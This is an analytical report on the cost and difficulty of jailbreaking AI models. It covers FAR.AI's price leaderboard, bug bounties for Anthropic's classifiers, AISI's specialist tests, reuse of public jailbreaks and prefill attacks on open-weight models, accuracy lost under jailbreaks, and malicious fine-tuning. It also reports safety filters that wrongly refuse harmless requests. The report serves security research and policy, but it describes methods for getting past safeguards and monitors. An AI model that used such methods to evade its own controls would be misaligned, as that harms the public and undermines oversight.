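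Passing the standard is weaker evidence than failing it. Most of the techniques are public, and Timm and colleagues point out that weaknesses this easy to find are also easy to patch. A company could train its filters on the 67 techniques and pass without making its product much safer against other attacks. This is one reason FAR.AI plans to revise the list. A failure is harder to excuse, because it means that a combination of familiar methods works on the company's product when rival products block it.

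### How FAR.AI calculates the price

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing usage charges by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying each average by that number gives a total cost for the random search of about $3,650 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first stage alone took 40,000 queries per model, so a query to Grok cost at most about nine cents on average.

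An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and an average can make that one look too cheap. If a search turns up a technique that works and then 29 minor variations on it, the average cost falls by a factor of 30, but nobody has found a second weakness. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend up to the first success:

cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

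The attacker works on one domain and screens each candidate attack on eight requests before the full test of 103. A standard calculation gives 103 as the number of tests needed to distinguish an attack that works on 85 per cent of requests from one that works on 75 per cent. Detecting a five-point difference would take roughly four times as many. The estimates below show what the eight-request screen saves.

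| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Cyber was the cheapest domain for jailbreaking Grok 4.5 by average cost, at $24, which is the figure FAR.AI used in its announcement. But it was the most expensive by the cost of a first success, at $206, among the four domains where any attack succeeded. That would happen if many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea or only just reached the threshold, since the first-success calculation gives less weight to both.

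The redundancy factor handles the variations. For any two successful attacks, the overlap is the number of techniques they share divided by the number of different techniques in the pair, ignoring any that all candidates use. If there are n equally good attacks and every pair has the same overlap ρ, the general formula simplifies to

redundancy = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

For ten attacks, raising the overlap from 0.1 to 0.6 increases the factor from 1.9 to 6.4 and more than triples the estimated cost.

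This correction probably makes the estimated cost of a first success too high, because the attacker in the calculation draws candidates at random. If 63 candidates in 1,000 work, that attacker needs about 16 draws on average to find one, whether or not the 63 resemble each other. The overlap matters more to the developer, because a single fix might stop all the variations, and to anyone who wants a spare jailbreak for when that happens.

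### The gap between $58 and $14,000

FAR.AI describes the difference between the models as "over a hundredfold". The ranking is reliable, but the size of the ratio isn't, because the two prices were calculated differently. The $58 is an average over 63 successes, while the figure for the strong models is a lower bound on the cost of a first success, calculated with the 3/n rule for failed searches.

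The bound also seems to leave out the savings from screening. An attacker who drops each useless candidate after eight requests instead of 103 should pay about a thirteenth as much. If almost nothing passed the screen on the strong models, the formula would give a bound near $1,100, yet the published figure is $14,200 with or without the screen. The same figure appears for biology on Grok and Gemini, although their prices differ, so it looks like a common ceiling rather than a separate estimate for each model.

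A fairer comparison leaves out screening on both sides. The bound is then 15 to 20 times the cost for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and two to seven times the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true gaps may be much larger, because the bound is only a minimum and there may be nothing to find, but the data don't establish a hundredfold difference.

Timm and colleagues varied most of the settings to test how much the results depended on them. When the screen ranged from one to 30 requests, the median cost over the five domains ranged from $122 to $323 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $979 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moving the threshold for a universal jailbreak between 60 and 90 per cent also changed the prices. The order of the models stayed the same throughout, so the leaderboard's ranking is more reliable than its prices.

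### What the price leaves out

Timm and colleagues say that for an attacker without FAR.AI's toolkit, the prices measure difficulty only in relative terms. According to the launch announcement, a person could find some of the ingredients in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. Building a system that tests hundreds of combinations of them would take a competent programmer far longer, although AI coding agents have presumably shortened the job.

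Account bans would also add to the attacker's costs. A random search for one jailbreak on Grok 4.5 takes roughly 640 queries over the five domains, nearly all of them about weapons or hacking. If each query carried a 1 per cent risk of a ban, the attacker would lose about six accounts. At the hypothetical $10 per account used earlier, replacing them would cost more than the queries.

Other assumptions make the estimated price too high. A person who wants answers to a dozen questions doesn't need a jailbreak proven on 103, and can stop once the answers arrive. They can also judge the answers themselves, whereas the testers passed every response to three automated evaluators and left that expense out of their prices. Judging can cost more than the attack. At the $1.80 per answer that Souly and colleagues paid, one human rating costs about 20 times as much as a query to Grok.

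The automated judge rarely counted a failed jailbreak as a success, but it missed many real successes. Five members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 responses by hand, and compared with their final labels, the judge missed 24 per cent of successful jailbreaks. In biology it missed 20 out of 60. This may be partly because the testers took the expected content in the scoring guides from answers by a jailbroken DeepSeek model, so a correct answer that took a different approach could score poorly.

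Such errors matter most at the 75 per cent threshold. If an attack worked on every biology request and the judge missed a third of the successes at random, the judge would record about 48 successes out of 72. The threshold requires 54, so the attack would qualify only about 8 per cent of the time. At the average miss rate, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98 per cent to score 75 per cent. The errors can't be spread that evenly, or the expert's candidates could hardly have qualified 385 times on Grok 4.5. They still weaken the finding of "no universal jailbreak in biology", because some attacks on Grok or Gemini may have worked on most biology requests without reaching the recorded threshold.

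Judge error is less likely to explain the zeros on the strong models, because the judge would have had to miss nearly every success in all five domains, and in cyber it missed only 11 per cent. There is little direct evidence, however. The 200 hand-labelled responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no successes in the final labels, so they can't show how often the judge misses one, and the other hand-labelled responses came from older models. The labellers had at first marked five GPT-5.5 answers as successes, but the judge had rejected all five, and reviewers agreed with the judge on a second, blind reading. The reviewers reread only the responses on which the judge and labeller had disagreed, so the rereading could raise the judge's measured accuracy but not lower it.

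### Attacks that adapt

The leaderboard's largest gap is that it excludes attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left these out because they are expensive to run on hundreds of requests, but acknowledged that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed prompts stop making progress. A human specialist also adapts, so may find a universal jailbreak where the leaderboard's fixed combinations fail.

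Earlier results from FAR.AI suggest how much this could matter. In July 2025 its researchers tested a system with several layers of filters. According to the summary on the organisation's *News* page, conventional attacks succeeded on none of the catastrophic-risk requests, while an attack that targeted the layers one at a time succeeded on 71 per cent. In September 2026 an adaptive attack on Qoder, an AI coding tool, succeeded on 27 of 30 malicious cyber requests. Neither test involved Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the first shows that a system that blocks all the fixed attacks in a test can still fail often against adaptive ones.

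Adaptive automated search against deployed classifiers costs substantially more than trying fixed prompts. It also sends many queries to the live system, which gives monitors many more chances to flag the account. A company that examines only one message at a time would lose this advantage, while one that looks for long series of similar failed requests could close the account before the search finished. But the attacker needs only one search to succeed, and can then use the resulting prompt from a new account with no history of failures.

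### When somebody else has already paid

For most people who want a jailbreak, the relevant price is the price of using one already in circulation. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, as hosted by its Chinese developer. The model refused every harmful request made directly, including requests about chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

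They then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on every request without any change to its wording.

| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous model | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| New prompt that claims special authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| New text that supplies the start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

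The quarter of an hour covers only reusing an existing prompt. Nobody knows how long the original took to find. If the attacker's time is worth $40 an hour, reuse costs a one-time $10, or ten cents per answer for 100 answers, plus usage charges. Failed tries add almost nothing because the success rate is near 100 per cent. Developing a new attack took three to ten times as long, or about 45 minutes to two and a half hours.

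These times come from professionals. Struppek and colleagues say that people with little skill could carry out the attacks, which is easy to believe for the public prompt because it only has to be copied. A beginner would probably need longer than 45 and 150 minutes for the new attacks. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers had substance.

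Companies usually patch prompts that circulate widely, so this result is an exception. DeepSeek had either not tried to block this prompt or had failed to, even though the prompt had been public since the previous model. How long a jailbreak remains easy to reuse therefore depends on how quickly the developer responds, which evidently varies between developers. A fix to DeepSeek's hosted service would not reach copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

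Six months later, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found the same weakness in Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026). The model complied with 0.3 per cent of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4 per cent when they supplied the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time. A host can stop customers from writing the start of the model's answer, but nobody can stop a person who runs the model on their own machine. That person has a very cheap alternative to the retraining and editing that people have used to remove refusal from open weights.

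### Results since July

FAR.AI intended to update the leaderboard as new models appeared, but it announced no further edition on its *News* page between July and the start of December 2026. By then OpenAI and Google had released newer models than those on the leaderboard. Other organisations' tests give some idea of whether the pattern has lasted.

An August ranking by the security company F5 has the same models at the top and bottom as FAR.AI's. In the index described in *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), Claude Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The two organisations used different tests, so this agreement is unlikely to be an accident, but it doesn't confirm the prices.

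The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan, an AI security company, holds public competitions to break anonymous models and uses attacks from these competitions to test new releases. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
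|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

At 1.4 per cent, about one attempt in 70 succeeds, and at 6.2 per cent, about one in 16. If a query cost nine cents, the average success would cost about $6 at the lower rate and $1.50 at the higher. These figures are compatible with FAR.AI's $14,000 because Gray Swan counts a single break on a single request, while FAR.AI's price is for an attack that works on three-quarters of a domain. A model can occasionally fail on many different prompts without having a weakness that an attacker can rely on.

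As in July, Google's model is easier to break than OpenAI's. On the leaderboard, biology was the best-protected domain for Grok and Gemini, but on Gray Swan's tests all three models did slightly worse in biology than in chemistry. This suggests that the leaderboard's reassuring result for biology may not hold for other attacks. It doesn't show that companies have relaxed their biology filters, because the requests, attacks and models all differ.

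None of these rates measures how much a model's safeguards hinder its ordinary users. A chatbot that refused everything would come first on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Claude Fable 5's interface rejected all 360 plain requests, but its cybersecurity filters also block many harmless ones. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. It combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

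Gray Swan's competitions also show that jailbreaking skill is unevenly spread. In the tracker's totals for 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8 per cent of which broke a model. Nearly three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the rest averaged more than 130 successes each. In a challenge that ran from 16 to 27 November, the rate of successful attempts also varied by model, from 0.3 per cent on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the most vulnerable of 24 models.

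## Human testers, bounties and government trials

Human specialists, unlike the leaderboard's fixed combinations, can adapt to a model's replies, but usage charges don't include the cost of their time. A tester might work on one model for a week and spend only a few dollars on queries. Even an attacker with plenty of money still has to find someone with the skill to do the work.

Hours are a rough measure of effort because testers' skill varies widely, as it did in Gray Swan's competitions. The figure also depends on whose hours a study counts. The time a successful tester spent is a fair guide to what a talented attacker would need. Counting everyone's time, including that of testers who found nothing, can give a far larger figure, which is closer to what a mixed crowd would need to get a result.

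### How a trial works

Companies often recruit testers through a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that Anthropic ran to test new filters. Eight hundred people applied through HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their experience, free time and ethical judgement. They ranged from university professors and professional testers to newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked.

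Their task was to find one method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was mainly concerned about novices, who couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. An automated judge compared each answer with what a version of Claude without safeguards would write, and passed answers that scored at least half as well. A universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions, a stricter requirement than the leaderboard's 75 per cent.

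Testers get help that a criminal would not. Anthropic explained how the filters worked, told testers which of their answers had passed, and let them try again. In later trials it also gave them practice questions with marking schemes and covered their usage charges.

A trial also works only if testers can keep setting off the filters without losing their accounts. In Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, or nearly 900 each. If each exchange had carried a 1 per cent risk of a ban, the average participant would have lost about nine accounts.

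### Anthropic's trials in 2025

The bounty ran for two months. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, using usage logs and the hours testers said they worked, which may have been too high. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. Nine passed on more than six, but when the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, with a maximum of $15,000 per report.

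The scores probably overstate even the partial successes. Many of the highest-scoring answers were very long and padded with loosely related detail, which raised their scores without helping an attacker much. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged an answer. The filter itself had worked, although that distinction would have mattered little to a real attacker.

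The main weakness of this result is that the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict for practical use. The result therefore shows only that filters this strict can withstand thousands of hours of attack.

Anthropic then built a more practical version. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. On a set of 10,000 machine-written attacks, it cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The bounty's testers had attacked the prototype, not this version, though these figures often appear beside the thousands of hours of human testing.

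The classifiers held up less well in the public demonstration. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours over a week trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. It had announced the prizes only on the third day, so a lack of interest may partly explain why nobody succeeded earlier.

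Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants had a grader that told them at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, although it would normally have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fixed any weakness it found.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in the prototype in 4,720 hours. By the 3/n rule for failed searches, finding one would probably have taken more than about 1,600 hours of an average tester's time. Testers in the demonstration found one in 3,700 hours, but the winners, a team of two, had only a week, so their own time was a small part of that total.

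### The 2026 successor

The filters of 2025 checked the prompt and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads the two together, because an answer can look harmless without the prompt. This caught more attacks but used 50 per cent more computing than the older filters.

The system reduces computation by running a small check before a larger one. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger filter, and the two scores together determine whether the answer is blocked. The probe can have a low threshold for flagging traffic because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

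The researchers tested four designs with human testers. They called an attack a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | High-risk flaws found | Testers' queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
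| One filter that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final design adds about 1 per cent to computing, compared with 23.7 per cent a year earlier. In December 2025 the design flagged about 0.05 per cent of queries on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic compares this with the earlier rate of 0.38 per cent, but the table shows that a version with the old design had already reached 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement in refusals didn't come from the redesign.

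The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. At the rate for the oldest design, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 such flaws on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. They would have turned up 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about a third of the time. The trial therefore suggests an improvement but does not establish one. The 3/n rule gives a minimum of about 580 hours for a universal jailbreak, less than for the 2025 prototype, because testers spent less time looking for one.

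For the last two designs, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize and gave testers more guidance. Each change could have affected how many flaws testers found, which makes the trials harder to compare.

The four universal jailbreaks of the oldest design took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the testers' own account, and the one for the second design took 100 hours. These figures include only testers who succeeded, leaving out the time spent by those who found nothing.

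A system can have a universal jailbreak even if nobody wins its bounty. No participant found one for the third design, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI uses a few specialists rather than a crowd. In one comparison, these specialists looked for universal jailbreaks in two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to find one in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. Both jailbreaks got the models to comply with a similar share of biological misuse requests.

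The factor of 40 compares the time taken for two different tasks. The expert spent 10 minutes on the first system, mostly finding and applying a weakness that was already public. The second system took seven hours, mostly because the expert had to develop something new. The comparison is still encouraging, because it suggests that the known attacks had stopped working on the better-defended system.

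AISI stresses that the rise does not apply everywhere. Its other comparisons, some from the talk by Davies, show that protection was uneven in 2025.

| What AISI compared | Faster to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Different kinds of request | 10 minutes for other harmful content | 5 hours for biological misuse |

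Companies have concentrated their strongest filters on biology, where few legitimate users need the blocked material. Jailbreaking was often much easier outside biology, and even within a protected subject some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Davies also reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. Using attacks from a public Gray Swan competition, AISI compared models' resistance with their scores on a difficult science test. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), with differences in test scores accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the progress in resistance to the money and effort that some companies put into building and testing defences, but it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

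AISI's published results from 2026 concern hacking, not biology. Its specialists took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks the model carried out over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

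The six hours needed for cyber in 2026 and the seven for biology in 2025 can't establish a trend, because the subjects differ. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes AISI needed for non-biological requests in 2025. OpenAI may have extended serious protection to hacking since then, although the 10-minute figure may have involved another kind of request.

### Prizes as price signals

A bounty roughly indicates what a company thinks it has to offer to attract skilled people. Anthropic's top reward rose from $15,000 in the first trial to $25,000 and then $35,000 in later ones. The increase is consistent with jailbreaks becoming harder to find, but it could also mean that Anthropic wanted more testers or more work on universal attacks. For the last two designs, it cut the rewards for narrower attacks and raised those for universal ones.

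A tester who won $25,000 for 27 hours' work would have earned more than $900 an hour. But averaged over all participants' time, the first bounty paid about $20 an hour and the public demonstration about $15. Skilled professionals would rarely work for that, so many participants must have come for the challenge or the reputation, or because they expected to be among the few winners.

In a bounty, one company sets the payment in advance, decides who may take part and judges which submissions are acceptable, so the payment is not a market price, which comes from buyers and sellers who can go elsewhere. The company pays for information that lets it fix a vulnerability, whereas a criminal would want the vulnerability to stay open and might pay more for a jailbreak that nobody else knows about.

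Some companies pay nothing for jailbreaks. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 was unpaid in August 2026, and Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their schemes for reporting flaws. The absence of a bounty doesn't show what a jailbreak costs to find. The article also cites a warning from Anthropic that researchers without a well-paid legitimate outlet may be tempted to sell jailbreaks on a black market.

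The largest sum on offer in Gray Swan's contests is also a poor guide to the cost of a jailbreak because it rewards a different kind of attack. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company launched a competition with $300,000 in prizes in October 2026. The competition rewards indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hijacks somebody else's AI agent, for example by hiding instructions on a web page, whereas jailbreaking involves a user who wants forbidden help. The $300,000 is also the whole prize pool rather than the price of one attack.

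Gray Swan's experience is more useful as evidence about time and skill. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that testers in the first contest, in September 2024, often broke Chinese open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, he said, though clever testers could usually break them within about a day. AISI found similar unevenness.

Fredrikson also says the pool of people able and willing to test the best models has shrunk, because setting up attacks on agents takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot. Formal training still seems to matter less than practice. The most successful tester on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience.

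### The jailbreak that an automated search missed

On 29 July 2026 FAR.AI announced that its leaderboard tests had found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days later, an AI Frontiers article co-written by FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had made the same model help with cyberattacks.

The finder was most likely AISI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a safety report dated 9 July 2026, says that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing. Its specialists often needed only hours. Some of the jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

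AISI had much more information about the target than FAR.AI's method assumes. OpenAI let AISI's specialists read the exact wording of the policy that the filters enforce and the reasoning of the model that checks answers, and see in real time how the filters classified each attempt. An outsider sees little more than whether an answer arrives. The specialists could also change their approach after each failure.

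The two teams probably tested different versions of the safeguards as well. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, so FAR.AI, which tested the commercial product, may have faced stronger defences. Both results can therefore be correct. However, AISI expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks, so the repairs are weak evidence that none remained.

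OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor-hours in an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak completed 10 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test, compared with 83 per cent with them off. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same jailbreak completed none of the tasks.

At a hypothetical $1 per processor-hour, the search would have cost $700,000, or 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000 bound. AISI's specialists still found universal jailbreaks, often within hours. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, ten hours of their time would cost $2,000, so FAR.AI's bound applies only to its own kind of search.

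The $2,000 figure would be too low for an outsider, though. It leaves out the years the specialists spent learning the work. OpenAI also notes that its regular outside testers build up knowledge of its safeguards from one launch to the next. An outsider would start without that knowledge and without being able to see inside the filters, and OpenAI may restrict or ban an account that repeatedly asks for prohibited help. None of these trials measured how long the same specialists would take using ordinary accounts subject to those bans.

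## How useful jailbroken answers are

The leaderboard test by Timm and colleagues ends once a model complies, so it does not measure whether the instructions would work or what a person could do with them. Someone with a jailbroken answer still has to understand it, notice what is missing, get hold of materials or a target, and do the work. The jailbreak adds nothing if they could have done the same with a search engine.

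### Accuracy lost to a jailbreak

The quality of a dangerous answer is hard to judge. Only an expert can tell whether the answer is right, and even an expert can't tell whether the model would have done better without the jailbreak. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They used 1,000 school mathematics problems, some harder competition problems, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions related to biosecurity.

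They instructed some Llama 3.1 models to refuse one of these subjects and trained others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded the mathematics problems to involve bombs or drugs, which set off the model's own refusals. To check that strange wording alone did not cause mistakes, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and calculated

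jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so a refusal does not count as a mistake.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94 per cent of the school problems. The most damaging attack, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, cut that rate by about 91 per cent, to roughly one problem in twelve. At the 25 cents per successful use calculated earlier, each correct answer would cost about $3. The bigger problem is that an attacker without expertise can't tell which of the twelve answers is correct.

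Retraining the model to answer again barely reduced its accuracy. Filling the prompt with many examples of compliance also preserved nearly all of the accuracy, but it worked on fewer than 20 per cent of the biology questions. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers to more than 99 per cent of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent.

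Losses in mathematics and biology can't be compared directly, because guessing limits how much accuracy a model can lose on four-option biology questions. A model that guesses is right 25 per cent of the time, so one that normally scores 79 per cent can lose at most about 68 per cent of its accuracy by guessing, while in mathematics it can lose nearly all of it.

Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The jailbreak tax was about the same at all three sizes for most attacks, and they concluded that more capable models do not reduce it.

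### Stronger models lose less

Researchers at Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion a year later in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most came from experienced testers attacking real safeguards, and 19 disguise the request in a code that the model has to decode. The models answered five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. For each combination, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might.

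| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with one | Average share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

With maximum reasoning, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five test sets. An attacker would therefore get better answers from the newer model, even though the jailbreak reduced its accuracy. Most of that loss came from one set, on planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA, where accuracy fell from 97 to 73 per cent. The average loss on the other four sets was 3.5 per cent.

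Weaker models often failed because they could not decode the question. In a sample of answers from three of the models, decoding success correlated closely with accuracy (r = 0.79). Accuracy also fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. The average drop across the models was 21.8 per cent on the most demanding set and 12.0 per cent on the least demanding, though five sets are too few to establish a pattern.

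An attacker can choose a jailbreak that works better than average. One automated search produced prompts that got past Anthropic's filter on 92 to 100 per cent of 25 harmful biology requests, and the strongest model lost only about 2 per cent of its accuracy when given them. The prompts that evaded the filter best did not reduce accuracy more than the others. However, most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past current filters, so the low average loss of accuracy doesn't mean they are all usable.

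Jailbreaks reduced performance more on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The model worked as an agent that could search the web and delegate work to other agents. Its average score without a jailbreak was 58.6 per cent. Nine jailbreaks reduced that by 40 per cent on average, with losses from 1.7 to 75.6 per cent. The researchers call this result preliminary. The agent often failed to stay in the code it was supposed to use, which a monitor would have noticed, and an attacker who adapted the jailbreaks better might lose less performance.

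Small losses in accuracy can add up over a long task. If a project has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it gets all 20 right about 12 per cent of the time. If accuracy on each step falls by 7.7 per cent, to about 83 per cent, the model gets all 20 right only about 2.5 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that nobody notices and corrects a mistake, so it fits a novice better than an expert.

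### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies disagree about whether jailbreaking degrades stronger models' answers less, but they tested different attacks. In the 2025 study, by Nikolić and colleagues, the largest losses came from attacks in which a second model rewrites the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested no attack that needs a second model. A stronger target can decode a disguised question more reliably, but if the rewriting garbles the question, the target can't recover what is missing. Garbling may explain only part of the loss, though, because Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question.

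The models also differ. The Llama 3.1 models date from 2024 and do not reason at length before answering, while the smallest loss in the Claude study occurred at maximum reasoning. Zhu and colleagues used questions that Claude would normally answer, so their test could miss cases where a model complies with a harmful request but withholds part of the answer. They also tested only their own company's models.

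Both studies found that the loss of accuracy varies greatly between attacks and is close to zero for some. Attackers can choose which attack to use, so the attacks with the smallest loss matter more than the average. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on lost accuracy when arguing that a model is safe. Their evidence supports this advice well for short questions, but less well for long tasks.

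### Training an open-weight model to do harm

The danger of a jailbroken answer also depends on what the model could do before anyone restricted it. With an open-weight model, an attacker can try to add skills as well as remove refusals. OpenAI tested this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

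The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. The earlier experiments on Llama showed that removing refusals alone costs a few dollars.

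OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology requires a model to give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss mainly with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below that threshold. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models scored about the same on average. The retrained model was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

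With extra training and a browser, gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests, even when DeepSeek could also browse the web. Without the extra training or a browser, at least one existing open-weight model matched or beat gpt-oss on most tests.

Hacking ability improved very little. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals gave it no advantage. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level ones. That many tries may be practical on an attacker's own copy of the software, but would be easy to notice on somebody else's network.

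Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk without significantly advancing what open-weight models could do. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group agreed that the retrained model did not reach "High" in biology, chemistry or hacking.

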